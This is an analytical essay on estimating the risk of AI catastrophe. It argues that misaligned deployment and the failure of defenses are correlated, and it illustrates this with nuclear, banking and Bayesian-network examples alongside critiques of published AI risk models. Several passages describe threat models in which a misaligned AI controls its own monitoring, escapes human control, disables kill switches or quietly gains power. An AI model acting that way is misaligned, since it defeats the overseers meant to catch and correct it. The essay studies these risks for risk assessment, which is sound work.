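In a *containment bypass* accident, radioactive material escapes by a route that avoids the containment building. For example, the valves between the reactor's high-pressure cooling system and some low-pressure pipes might fail, and the pipes might then burst outside the building, where its strength no longer matters. The NRC found that such accidents can be important to the total risk even if they are ten or a hundred times rarer than other types.

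The NRC also warned that averages over plant damage states can mislead. A third plant, Zion, seemed much less prone to bypass than Surry, largely because Zion had more core damage accidents of other kinds, which made bypass a smaller share of the total. In absolute terms, the two containments performed about equally well. A company could improve its conditional ratio in the same way, by having more harmless misaligned deployments.

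The comparison between plants also shows a negative correlation. The study's two boiling water reactors, Grand Gulf and Peach Bottom, had early containment failure rates of about 50% and 56%, while its three pressurized water reactors had rates of 1%, 1% and 12%. But the boiling water reactors were also less likely to suffer core damage, so the absolute frequency of early failure or bypass was similar for both types. This differs from the pattern within one plant, where blackouts and earthquakes weakened both lines of defense. An analyst therefore can't assume that a correlation between developers also holds between good and bad years at one developer.

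### Five steps for AI

An analyst can apply the same method to AI as follows.

1. Choose the cases, using conditions that somebody could observe before anything goes wrong. Examples are whether a rival's plans set the release date, and whether the AI system has administrator rights over the company's security software. "The defenses are weak" is a poor definition, because nobody can tell which developers belong in that case without already knowing q.
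2. Give each case a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. The weights should reflect opportunities to deploy a misaligned system. If rushed developers release twice as many systems as others, they should count twice.
3. Estimate p, the chance of a misaligned deployment, and q, the chance that the defenses then fail, separately in each case. A drill at a calm company says little about q at a rushed one.
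4. Check that p and q are unrelated within each case. To do this, the analyst can imagine hearing that a misaligned deployment has happened there, and ask whether the news would change her estimate of q. If it would, she should split the case or use the changed estimate.
5. Multiply the weight, p and q in each case, and add the results.

The next table covers three kinds of release that a hypothetical developer faces over a year. In the third, the company is in a hurry and has also put the new AI system in charge of its own monitoring and network security.

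| | Ordinary | Rushed | Rushed, and the AI runs security | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1 |
| p, misaligned deployment | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.026 |
| q, defenses fail | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Weight × p | 0.0070 | 0.0150 | 0.0040 | 0.0260 |
| Weight × p × q | 0.0004 | 0.0045 | 0.0032 | 0.0081 |

The risk is about 0.8%, roughly twice the product of the averages (0.026 × 0.15 = 0.4%). The conditional ratio is 0.0081 / 0.026, or 31%.

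The third case resembles containment bypass. A misaligned system that controls the monitoring doesn't have to get past it, so most of the defenses fail at once. This case has only 5% of the weight and is the least common source of misaligned deployments, at 0.004, but dropping it to simplify the model would leave out 40% of the risk. The IAEA allows analysts to drop rare plant damage states but asks them to show that this does not seriously understate the risk, and to take special care with states that could lead to a large or early release.

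Another IAEA check also applies here. The frequencies of all the plant damage states should add up to the core damage frequency from Level 1, to confirm that the analysts have not left out a sequence or counted one twice. In this example, the chances of a misaligned deployment add up to 2.6%. If the analyst's separate estimate for the company as a whole was 10%, she has left out a case or got some of the numbers wrong.

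### Cases that are too broad

Splitting helps only if it separates the good conditions from the bad ones. Suppose an experienced safety team is at work during half of the rushed releases in the table and has quit before the other half. With the team, p is 0.02 and q is 0.10. Without it, p is 0.10 and q is 0.50. The averages are still 0.06 and 0.30, so the table looks correct. But because p and q are correlated within the rushed case, the average of p × q is 0.026 instead of 0.018, which raises the total risk from about 0.8% to 1.0%.

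The fourth step is meant to catch this. If the analyst learns of a misaligned deployment during a rushed release, she should suspect that the safety team had gone and expect worse defenses than her 0.30 implies. She can then either split the case or keep it whole and use the q that applies after such a deployment, which is 0.052 / 0.12, or 43%. Keeping it whole gives exactly the right total, but she would have to work out the 43%, and the easiest way to do that is probably to think about the two situations separately.

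She also needs the second option when the deployment itself damages the defenses, just as the accident at Fukushima Daiichi made the response there harder. Separate cases based on prior conditions cannot capture this damage, because it does not exist until the deployment happens.

Separating cases does not always change the estimate much. Merging the two kinds of rushed release in the table would lower the estimated risk by only 5%, because p is nearly the same in both (0.06 and 0.08). Keeping them separate may still be worthwhile, because a manager who saw only the merged case would not learn how much of the risk comes from giving the AI system control of security.

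### The same model as a Bayesian network

When there are several shared causes, it is hard to assign weights to all the combinations directly. A Bayesian network calculates those weights from smaller probability tables. Its diagram has arrows from causes to effects, and each variable has a table giving the probabilities of its values for every combination of its direct causes' values.

In this invented network, race pressure has arrows to safety culture and outside oversight. Safety culture has arrows to misaligned deployment, detection, response and containment. Oversight has arrows only to misaligned deployment and response. This assumes that a regulator can delay a release or order a shutdown but doesn't run the company's monitors or networks.

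The chance of high race pressure is 30%. The next two variables depend on it:

| | Low race pressure | High race pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety culture is weak | 20% | 60% |
| Outside oversight is weak | 40% | 70% |

The others depend on culture and oversight:

| Culture | Oversight | Misaligned deployment | Detection fails | Response fails | Containment fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 1% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
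| Strong | Weak | 3% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Weak | Strong | 8% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Weak | Weak | 20% | 70% | 80% | 60% |

As in the earlier example with three separate defenses, a catastrophe requires all of them to fail.

The calculation begins with the chance of each combination of culture and oversight. Both are weak with probability 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 under high race pressure and 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.4 under low race pressure, which adds up to 18.2%. From there the steps are the same as before:

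| Culture, oversight | Weight | Weight × misaligned deployment | All defenses fail | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, strong | 37.2% | 0.37% | 2.4% | 0.01% |
| Strong, weak | 30.8% | 0.92% | 4.8% | 0.04% |
| Weak, strong | 13.8% | 1.10% | 21.0% | 0.23% |
| Weak, weak | 18.2% | 3.64% | 33.6% | 1.22% |
| Total | 100% | 6.04% | | 1.51% |

If a misaligned AI is deployed, the chance that all the defenses fail is 1.51 / 6.04, or 25%. The average chance that they all fail is 11.4%, and multiplying this by the 6.04% average chance of misaligned deployment gives 0.69%, less than half the true figure of 1.51%. Multiplying the four separate averages for deployment, detection, response and containment gives 0.49%.

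The model has four cases, and race pressure only helps set their weights. Once the analyst knows the culture and the oversight, learning about race pressure doesn't change her estimates for deployment or the defenses, because in the model it affects them only through culture and oversight.

An analyst with time for only one split should therefore choose a condition that acts directly on both the release and the defenses, even if something else causes it. Splitting on culture alone, and multiplying the average p and q within each case, gives 1.38%, which is close to the correct 1.51%. Splitting on race pressure alone, though it is the root cause here, gives 0.85%, which closes only a fifth of the gap between 0.69% and 1.51%. Plenty of companies under pressure have a strong culture, and some without pressure have a weak one, so the high-pressure and low-pressure cases are both much too broad.

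### Updating on a misaligned deployment

A Bayesian network can also run backwards, from an effect to its likely causes. Suppose the analyst learns that the company has deployed a misaligned system. Culture and oversight are both weak in 3.64 of the 6.04 percentage points, so the chance of that combination rises from 18% to 60%. The same rule updates everything else:

| | Before the news | After the news |
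|---|---|---|
| High race pressure | 30% | 54% |
| Weak safety culture | 32% | 79% |
| Weak oversight | 49% | 76% |
| Detection fails | 43% | 61% |
| Response fails | 41% | 65% |
| Containment fails | 46% | 56% |
| All three fail | 11% | 25% |

The news has changed what the analyst should believe about the company, whose culture she couldn't see, but it hasn't damaged the company's defenses. If an audit then finds that the culture is strong, the chance that all three defenses fail drops from 25% to 4%.

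Multiplying the updated chances of failure for detection, response and containment gives 22%, lower than the 25% chance that all three fail, because the analyst is still uncertain about the culture, which affects all three.

The risk estimate also depends on how the misaligned system was discovered. If the company's own monitors found it, this network wrongly gives a risk of zero, because detection has worked and a catastrophe in the network requires all three defenses to fail. Some risk remains, because an alert is of no use if nobody acts on it.

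A more realistic rule is that a catastrophe happens if containment fails and either detection or response also fails. The tables stay the same, but the risk rises from 1.5% to 2.9% and the conditional ratio from 25% to 48%. The product of averages also rises, to 1.9%, so ignoring the correlation now underestimates the risk by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.2. Changing "and" to "or" in the rule therefore mattered about as much as the correlation. An analyst who models the shared causes carefully could still badly underestimate the risk by treating detection and response as two separate chances to stop a catastrophe, when they are successive steps that must both succeed.

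### Table size, feedback and false precision

The network needs 17 probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no causes needs 2ᵏ, one for each combination of the causes' values. Listing the probability of every combination of all seven variables would take 127 numbers. The number of probabilities the network needs grows quickly as the analyst adds arrows. If race pressure also acted directly on deployment and on each defense, the network would need 29. If deployment and the three defenses each had five causes, those four tables alone would need 128, or 972 if each cause had three levels instead of two.

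Jackson and colleagues write that Bayesian networks are limited by the number of probabilities they require, the computing needed for large ones, and the difficulty of getting reliable figures from experts. An expert who has to fill in a table of 128 rows won't have good intuitions about every row and will probably start using a rule of thumb. It would then be better to state the rule and drop the table.

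A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so a variable can't affect its own causes. But AI development does have feedback loops. A profitable release can increase race pressure, which leads to more hurried releases, while a public incident can lead to stronger oversight and fewer hurried releases. The usual solution is to copy the network for each year and draw arrows from one year to the next, so that an incident in 2027 affects oversight in 2028. However, this adds causes to the tables and requires the analyst to estimate how quickly regulators and companies react. Leaving the loops out is reasonable for a single release, but much less so for an estimate that covers decades.

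The most serious problem is that a network turns invented numbers into precise-looking results. If the chance of misaligned deployment with weak culture and weak oversight were 10% instead of 20%, the total risk in the original example would fall from 1.5% to 0.9%, and nobody could say which input is better. The conditional ratio changes much less proportionally, from 25% to 21%, so this network's estimate of how much the defenses worsen after a misaligned deployment is more stable than its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. An honest report would give the result as "around 1 or 2%, with a ratio about twice the average", followed by the assumptions that matter most.

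### Networks that already exist

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that public attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between the probabilities of different events. They recommend basing estimates on the logical links between the steps of a scenario, and describe one possible system in which regulators would require developers to do this and independent experts would audit the results. Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals for AI risk models, one based on detailed scenarios and the other on a Bayesian network for setting risk thresholds. They consider it an advantage of networks that analysts can update them with new test results and incidents.

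The most complete public example for misaligned AI is a network in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* by TD_Pilditch (2022), a specialist in modeling complex inferences who does not claim to be an expert on AI. In this network, an existential catastrophe requires that somebody build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that the AGI have misaligned goals, be able to escape human control, and have enough power to cause the catastrophe. When all four conditions hold, the chance of catastrophe is 95% if people want to deploy the system and 10% if they don't.

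This design keeps the tables manageable. The final variable has five direct causes and therefore 32 rows, but 30 of them are zero because at least one of the four requirements is missing. Only the other two, 95% and 10%, needed an estimate. TD_Pilditch also color-coded each number by whether it followed from logic, came from earlier analyses, or was a placeholder that experts had not yet studied. This is a good way to guard against false precision, though the results are still given to two decimal places. The model gives a 5.32% chance of catastrophe by 2070 if somebody has built an AGI, and 11.22% by 2100, with standard deviations of 3.42 and 6.86 percentage points.

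The network has a shared cause of the kind that matters here. If the people deploying the AGI don't understand the setting they are putting it into, it is more likely to have misaligned goals and also more likely to escape control. Both chances are 80% if the people don't understand and 60% if they do, and the chance that they don't is 40% by 2070. So, given a workable design, both things go wrong with probability

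0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 47.2%

The product of averages is 0.68 × 0.68, or 46.2%. The shared cause has little effect because 60% and 80% are close together. A model can include an arrow and still contain little correlation, so a reviewer has to check the tables to see how much there is.

Another part of the network has the opposite effect. When people can see that an AGI has misaligned goals and could escape control, the chance that they want it falls from 80% to 1%. The most dangerous systems are therefore less likely to be deployed if people can see the danger. TD_Pilditch gives them only a 50% chance of seeing it by 2070.

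The network gives a 20% chance that the world's systems are connected in a way that would let an AGI cause a catastrophe. No arrow in the diagram leads to this variable, so the chance is the same whether or not the people deploying the AGI understand what they are doing. If the chance were instead 35% where they don't understand and 10% where they do, the average would still be 20%, but the chance of misaligned goals, escape from control and sufficient power all occurring together would rise from 9.4% to 11.1%. The network also has no separate variables for detection and response after deployment, and it calculates each year's risk without using what happened in earlier years. TD_Pilditch describes the results as optimal given the stated assumptions. That is fair as a description of the arithmetic, but leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, and it is easier to overlook than a number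 in a table.

Modelers have also turned Carlsmith's six premises into an interactive program, which keeps his chain of multiplied probabilities but lets users compare different experts' answers and see how widely they vary. A group that met to discuss it had trouble with premise 4, that some deployed systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage. The group saw that premise 3, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, could be true in very different worlds. In one, a careful project is already using a safe AI system for defense when a reckless competitor deploys a dangerous one. In another, early warnings have led to a strong response without help from a safe AI system. In a third, a misaligned system appears so suddenly that nobody has time to respond. In a fourth, progress is slow but every system is misaligned.

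The chance of a trillion dollars of damage differs across these worlds, and so does the chance that people can recover from it. An expert who gives a single number for premise 4 has to average over all four worlds in their head, weighting each by how likely it is given premise 3, then repeat this for premise 5 with new weights. Writing down the four worlds would make this work easier to check, and would show whether two experts disagree about the defenses or about which world they expect to be in.

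The group also thought that a trillion dollars of damage was an awkward stopping point for some scenarios. An AI system that gained power legally and quietly, by being useful, might not do that much visible damage before it was too late to remove. Using separate cases can't fix this, because the calculation would still leave out such a catastrophe. The analyst would have to choose an earlier end state, such as the misaligned deployment itself.

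## Modeling the dependence with a correlation parameter

An analyst may believe that the companies most likely to deploy a misaligned system also tend to have worse defenses, but be unable to sort misaligned deployments into cases because haste, staffing and culture vary by degree and nobody outside the companies has measured them. She can instead keep her two averages and add a *latent correlation*, a number that represents how strongly unobserved conditions link the two failures.

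### One hidden factor

A *copula* is a function that combines two distributions into a joint distribution without changing either. For two events, it takes the probability of each and returns the probability that both occur. The simplest copula multiplies the two probabilities, which assumes the events are independent.

The *Gaussian copula* allows for dependence, and an analyst can construct it from a single hidden factor. Let M be the state of the AI industry, on a scale where 0 is average and higher numbers are worse. Each failure also depends on its own luck, A for deployment and B for the defenses:

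X = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × A

Y = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × B

M, A and B are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. X and Y then follow it too, and their correlation is ρ, the latent correlation. A misaligned deployment happens if X is above one threshold, and the defenses fail if Y is above another. The analyst sets the thresholds so that the probability of each event matches her average for it. For the averages of 4.8% and 16% in the earlier example of careful and racing developers, the thresholds are 1.665 and 0.994.

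For any given M, the two failures are unrelated and have these probabilities:

p(M) = Φ((√ρ × M − 1.665) / √(1 − ρ))

q(M) = Φ((√ρ × M − 0.994) / √(1 − ρ))

Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. The conditional ratio is the average of p × q over all values of M, divided by 0.048. This amounts to having infinitely many cases, arranged on a line from good to bad. At a latent correlation of 0.5, some points on the line are:

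| State of the industry | Chance of a misaligned deployment | Chance that the defenses fail |
|---|---|---|
| Good (M = −1) | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| Average (M = 0) | 0.9% | 8% |
| Bad (M = 1) | 9% | 34% |
| Very bad (M = 2) | 36% | 72% |

In average conditions, the two failures happen together less than once in a thousand times. But misaligned deployments mostly happen in worse conditions, where M averages about 1.5. The next table gives the result for several latent correlations, with the averages fixed at 4.8% and 16%.

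| Latent correlation | Conditional ratio | Risk of catastrophe | Risk ÷ product of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 8% | 0.4% | 0.5 |
| 0 | 16% | 0.8% | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 28% | 1.3% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 2.5% | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 84% | 4.0% | 5.3 |

A latent correlation of about 0.5 therefore gives nearly the same answer as the careful and racing cases, where the ratio was 51%.

This ρ of 0.5 is easily confused with two other correlations. The ordinary correlation between the two yes-or-no events is only 0.22 here, and it couldn't exceed 0.51 even if every misaligned deployment ended in catastrophe, because the defenses fail more often than misaligned deployments happen. The other is the r in the covariance formula, which was exactly 1 for the careful and racing cases. An analyst who took a value for either correlation from another source and used it as ρ would get the wrong ratio.

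The two equations give M the same weight, but the weights can differ. If M, the state of the industry, has a weight of 0.9 in the first equation and 0.3 in the second, the latent correlation is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The weights affect the risk only through this product, so for a given correlation, the risk is the same whether bad conditions mainly cause deployments or mainly weaken defenses.

### Copulas that agree until failures become rare

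The Gaussian copula is a convenient choice, but nothing about AI companies implies it. Another common one is the Clayton copula, which has a parameter θ instead of ρ:

C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ)

Here u and v are the chances of the two failures, and C is the chance of both. With θ at 0.43, it gives the same 52% ratio as the Gaussian copula does at 0.5. If the analyst keeps both parameters fixed and applies the copulas to rarer failures, they no longer agree:

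| Chance of each failure | Chance of the second given the first, Gaussian | Chance of the second given the first, Clayton |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% and 16% | 52% | 52% |
| 1% and 1% | 13% | 24% |
| 0.1% and 0.1% | 5% | 21% |

As the failures become rarer, the Gaussian figure falls toward zero while the Clayton figure never goes below about 20%. The choice of copula therefore matters a lot to an analyst who measures how often small failures of testing and monitoring coincide and then uses the same parameter for catastrophes. She can't determine from the small failures which copula is right for the large ones, and in the last row the choice changes the figure by a factor of four. If she instead estimates the ratio directly for the two events she cares about, the choice hardly matters, because she can tune either copula to match.

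### Defaults and losses in bad years

Banks have faced a similar problem for decades, with much better data. The expected loss on a loan is the probability that the borrower defaults times the *loss given default*, the fraction of the money the lender then fails to recover. In a bad year, more borrowers default, and lenders recover a smaller fraction of the money because the borrowers' assets are worth less. In the early 2000s, however, commercial models of credit risk commonly treated loss given default as constant or as independent of the probability of default.

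Altman, Brady and colleagues (2003), in *The Link Between Default and Recovery Rates*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2005, studied about 1,300 defaulted corporate bonds, mostly American. They took the market price of a bond just after default as the amount recovered. These are some of their 20 years of data on high-yield ("junk") bonds, with recoveries converted into losses:

| Year | Share of bonds defaulting | Loss given default |
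|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1.3% | 38% |
| 1990 | 10.1% | 77% |
| 1993 | 1.1% | 43% |
| 1997 | 1.3% | 46% |
| 2001 | 9.8% | 75% |

Over 1982–2001, a straight line through the default rates explains 51% of the variation in recoveries, and a curve explains about 65%.

These data let us compare the product of averages with real losses. Counting each year equally, the average default rate was 3.5% and the average loss given default was 58%, which multiply to 2.04%. The true average loss, ignoring missed interest payments, was 2.27%, or 12% more. The error was fairly small despite the strong correlation because default rates varied by a factor of twelve, but losses given default only doubled, from 38% to 77%. Since loss given default cannot exceed 100%, an average of 58% meant the product could not have been too low by a factor of more than about 1.7. An AI risk analyst who starts with a conditional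 ratio of 16% could be too low by a larger factor.

Altman and colleagues report a larger error. In their simulations, average and worst-case losses were both about 30% higher when defaults and loss given default rose together. They simulated a bank with 250 loans 100,000 times, and in each run a shared economic shock and a separate shock to each borrower determined who defaulted. When loss given default varied randomly between 10% and 50%, independently of the economy, average losses were about the same as when it was fixed at 30%. They rose only when loss given default depended on the shared shock. That version assumed a perfect link, with the worst economy always producing the largest loss given default, so 30% is close to the most that correlation could add with those inputs.

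The evidence for the correlation has weaknesses. It rests on 20 annual figures, and Altman and colleagues left out Texaco's huge 1987 default. That default followed a lawsuit, and investors recovered over 80%. Altman and colleagues say including it would make the results less impressive but still significant. They also cite work by Hu and Perraudin, who found a correlation of only about −0.2 between default and recovery rates in quarterly data. Quarterly figures are noisy, though, because some quarters have very few defaults.

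Recessions don't explain the link well. Economic growth explained less than 10% of the variation in recoveries, and the link remained when Altman and colleagues removed recession years. They attribute it mainly to supply and demand. Few investors specialize in buying the bonds of failed companies, and when many companies fail together, those investors can't absorb all the bonds at the usual price. Similarly, if several AI companies deployed misaligned systems in the same month, they could end up competing for the same few experts and government responders, which would weaken the response even if every company had prepared as well as usual.

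Bruche and González-Aguado (2006), in *Recovery Rates, Default Probabilities and the Credit Cycle*, treated the shared cause as unobserved. In their model the credit market is in either an upturn or a downturn, and defaults and recoveries are independent once the state is known. They inferred the state from the defaults and recoveries themselves rather than from economic news. The inferred downturns lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with a little over a year for an ordinary recession, and typically began before the recession did. An analyst who had split the data into "recession" and "no recession" would therefore have classified many downturn years as good ones.

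They also calculated the loss that a portfolio of loans exceeds only 5% of the time. That loss was up to 1.7 times as large when they allowed for the link. This increase applies to a bad year, so it isn't comparable with the 12% error in the average.

Inferring a hidden state in this way requires a record of both failures. Bruche and González-Aguado had data on 1,078 defaults. An AI risk analyst has no such record, so she would have to choose the latent correlation by judgment.

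### A loss rate for downturns

International bank regulators responded with a rule that needs no correlation parameter. The Basel II standards determine how much capital banks must hold against losses. They require banks that estimate their own loss given default to use a figure that reflects a downturn, if a downturn would change the estimate. This figure is a *stressed ratio*, a conditional ratio estimated for bad conditions rather than average ones.

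The regulators' capital formula already contained a one-factor model, but only for defaults. In a 2001 draft, each borrower's fortunes depended on the economy with a weight of about 0.45 and on its own luck with a weight of about 0.89. This gives any two borrowers a latent correlation of 0.45², or about 0.2. Regulators could therefore calculate how many borrowers would default in a very bad year, but the formula had no equation for how much lenders would then lose on each one, which is the amount the downturn figure supplies.

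In the bond data, the loss given default averaged 72% in the four years when more than 5% of bonds defaulted. Multiplying this by the average default rate of 3.5% gives an expected loss of 2.53%, which is 11% too high, whereas the product of averages was 10% too low. Weighting each year's loss given default by that year's default rate gives 65%, which produces exactly the right expected loss, but a bank needs the whole yearly record to calculate it.

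In the example of the careful and racing developers, the stressed ratio is 60%, the value under racing. Multiplying it by 4.8% gives an estimate of 2.9%, compared with a true risk of 2.4% and a product of averages of 0.8%. The estimate is close to the true risk because most misaligned deployments in this example happen under racing. If careful developers caused most of them, it would greatly overstate the risk.

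### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers often handle dependence between two similar components with a single number called beta, the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes which disable all the components at once. If each of two components fails with probability Q,

P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers failures with a common cause, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. With Q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the result is 0.01 + 0.0081, or about 0.018. If the failures were independent, the result would be 0.010.

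A beta of 0.1 nearly doubles the chance of a joint failure here, but it has a much greater effect when the components are reliable. If each component fails one time in 1,000, both fail together one time in a million if they are independent, but about one time in 10,000 under the beta-factor formula. The joint failures of random pairs of programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment correspond to a beta of roughly 0.02.

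The method suits identical components, such as two pumps of the same model in the same room, maintained by the same crew. They have the same Q, and whatever breaks one tends to break the other. Two copies of an AI monitor watching the same agent are roughly comparable, since a trick that fools one will probably fool the other.

A misaligned deployment and a failure of the defenses are much less alike. Their probabilities are 4.8% and 16%, so a beta of 0.1 is ambiguous. If it means a tenth of misaligned deployments, the common cause has a probability of 0.48% and the conditional ratio is 24%. If it means a tenth of defense failures, the common cause has a probability of 1.6% and the ratio is 43%. The method also assumes that a common cause disables both components completely. Race pressure is more likely to make testing and monitoring somewhat worse, which the one-factor model can represent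 but the beta factor can't. Beta also can't be negative, so it can't describe developers who take more risks because their defenses are good.

### One unknown behind both numbers

A correlation may also come from the analyst's ignorance, as with the two valves whose shared failure rate was either 1% or 9%. For AI, one such unknown is how hard alignment is, which affects both the chance of a misaligned deployment and the chance that AI monitors fail. A simulation that draws these two probabilities separately will often combine easy alignment for the deployment with hard alignment for the monitors, although only one of these can be true.

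The error grows quickly with the uncertainty. Suppose p and q are both proportional to an unknown quantity D, the difficulty of alignment, and D has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the 95th percentile of D is 10 times its median, the standard deviation σ of the logarithm is ln(10) / 1.645, or 1.40. For any lognormal quantity,

average of D² ÷ (average of D)² = e^(σ²)

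Here the factor is e^1.96, or about 7.1, so drawing p and q independently would give an average risk about one seventh of the correct one. If the 95th percentile were 3 times the median, the factor would be 1.6.

Since a lognormal quantity has no upper limit, the formula can produce probabilities above 100%. Suppose p and q are both equal to D and the median is 1%. D exceeds 100% in only one run in 2,000, but those runs contribute about 30% of the average of D². Capping D at 100% lowers the factor from 7.1 to 5.7. In a simulation, drawing D once per run and calculating both p and q from it fixes the problem of sampling them separately.

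### Two simulations of AI risk

In 2022 a health economist entered a simulation in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy. He asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each step in a chain adapted from Carlsmith's premises. The simulation picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated the process 5,000 times. The headline result was a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and about half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%.

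Critics objected that the answers weren't independent. One of them imagined a forecaster who gives each of six steps a 10% probability and another who gives each step 99%. Their overall risks are 0.0001% and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation picks one of the two forecasters' answers at random for each step, almost every run includes at least one 10% answer, and the average risk falls to 2.6%.

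The economist agreed that this was the strongest objection to his method. He replied that the survey answers were not correlated enough to change his conclusions, and then tested this by keeping each respondent's answers together:

| | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed across people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers nearly halved the simple average, though the comparison is not exact because some people skipped questions. But the largest drop, from 9.6% to 1.6%, came from using the *geometric mean of odds*, an average that gives very low results much more influence.

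Some people reasonably defend that kind of average for combining several forecasters' opinions on one question. But the essay treated its 5,000 runs as possible worlds, and that kind of average doesn't give the overall chance of an event across possible worlds. If a world with a 1% risk and a world with a 49% risk are equally likely, the overall risk is 25%. A reader who accepts the essay's survey should therefore use a figure closer to 17% than to 1.6%. Some of the correlation may reflect respondents' general optimism or pessimism rather than an actual link between the steps.

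A second simulation, released in June 2026, uses a *bow-tie* diagram, which shows an accident's causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers on both sides. Here the accident is loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070. Each of six threats, such as deceptive AI systems and subverted off switches, can cause it only if all two or three of its barriers fail. The simulation multiplies the chance of each threat by the failure probabilities of its barriers and adds the results. Over 1,000 runs, the median probability of loss of control was 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

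This interval is surprisingly narrow, given that the inputs are rough guesses based on expert opinion. The chance that deceptive AI emerges, for example, ranges from 15% to 30%. The interval is narrow because the simulation draws all 23 left-hand inputs independently, so high and low draws mostly cancel out. If the inputs all rose and fell together, the same ranges would give a 90% interval from about 6% to 23%. The average would rise only slightly, to between 13% and 14%, because no single input varies much.

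The preprint's own sensitivity test supports this. Moving the six threat probabilities together from their lowest to their highest values raised the result from 8.2% to 17.9%, a range three times as wide as the published interval. Some barriers also appear under several threats. "Scalable alignment techniques" protects against three of the six, but the simulation draws its failure probability separately for each threat, as though failure against one were no evidence of failure against the others.

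The simulation also assumes that the barriers fail independently, which affects the average much more. With the central inputs, the risk is 12.4%. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as their individual failure probabilities allow, the risk would be 38%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, and the preprint acknowledges that assuming independence may lead it to underestimate correlated failures.

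On the right-hand side, the preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a 10-point scale and describes it as conditional on loss of control. But its formula includes the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the central inputs give about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that can happen together. The 1.85 is therefore not evidence that the barriers would keep the harm low after a loss of control.

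The inputs imply a conditional ratio for the worst consequence, which covers human marginalization, disempowerment and extinction. The three barriers against it have central failure probabilities of 70%, 65% and 50%, which multiply to 23%. The simulation uses the same ranges regardless of how control was lost. For example, it gives a global emergency shutdown, one of the three barriers, a 20% to 40% chance of working even when AI systems have already disabled the hardware failsafes and redundant kill switches.

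## Choosing numbers when there is little data

To model the link between misaligned deployment and weak defenses, an analyst needs at least one number that nobody has measured. Leaving it out, as some modelers prefer to do to avoid guessing, is also a guess, because it gives the same estimate as setting the dependence to zero.

### The case for assuming independence

SaferAI, an organization that models AI risks, has applied the method described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) to nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. Experts estimate these numbers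 for AI systems of different abilities, and a simulation draws from their estimates to produce a range for the yearly damage.

The method allows for some dependence. Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and each simulation run takes all its numbers from one expert, so a pessimist's estimates are used together. But the number of attackers doesn't rise with the chance of success, although Murray and colleagues say one could expect more people to attack when attacks work more often. Copulas, which link probabilities without changing their averages, could add this connection. SaferAI's researchers wrote online that they left copulas out because experts would have to estimate the extra parameters, and a badly estimated link might be no better than none. Experts' time is already a constraint, since a full set of human estimates for a single scenario cost $10,000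 and took eight weeks.

Jackson and colleagues, who include Murray, are more critical of the independence assumption. They call it "rarely justified" because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware evade detection. But they also see a drawback to dropping the assumption. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be correlated, or ten pairs for five parameters and forty-five for ten. They warn that the new parameters can be so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose.

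The number of pairs is a good reason not to estimate every correlation in a large cyber model. It is much less of a problem in a two-step estimate of AI catastrophe, which has only two probabilities and therefore one correlation. Splitting the defenses into detection, response and containment gives four probabilities and six correlations, but a modeler can set all six at once by using a few cases or a single hidden factor.

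Being unsure of the correlation isn't a good reason to use zero, either. With average probabilities of 4.8% for a misaligned deployment and 16% for a failure of the defenses, the Gaussian copula gave a conditional ratio of 8% at a latent correlation of −0.2 and 28% at 0.2. An analyst who considers the two correlations equally likely should use 18%, a little more than the 16% that independence implies. If she considers 0 and 0.5 equally likely, she should use 34%.

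### One big question or many small ones

A critic in the same online discussion doubted that SaferAI should break the problem into so many steps. He thought experts would give better estimates if someone showed them a new AI system and asked directly how much damage it would cause in a year. SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily, and they cited studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which detailed questions produced better estimates. They conceded that these studies might not apply to their kind of model.

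The critic called easier agreement a bad reason to split an estimate into steps. The critic argued that if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and that using a model the organizers chose hides this disagreement. The researchers answered that experts who disagree about a total may be picturing different scenarios, which narrow questions help to prevent. Both points seem right. Agreement on the steps shows that the experts understood the questions the same way, but the model may still connect the steps incorrectly.

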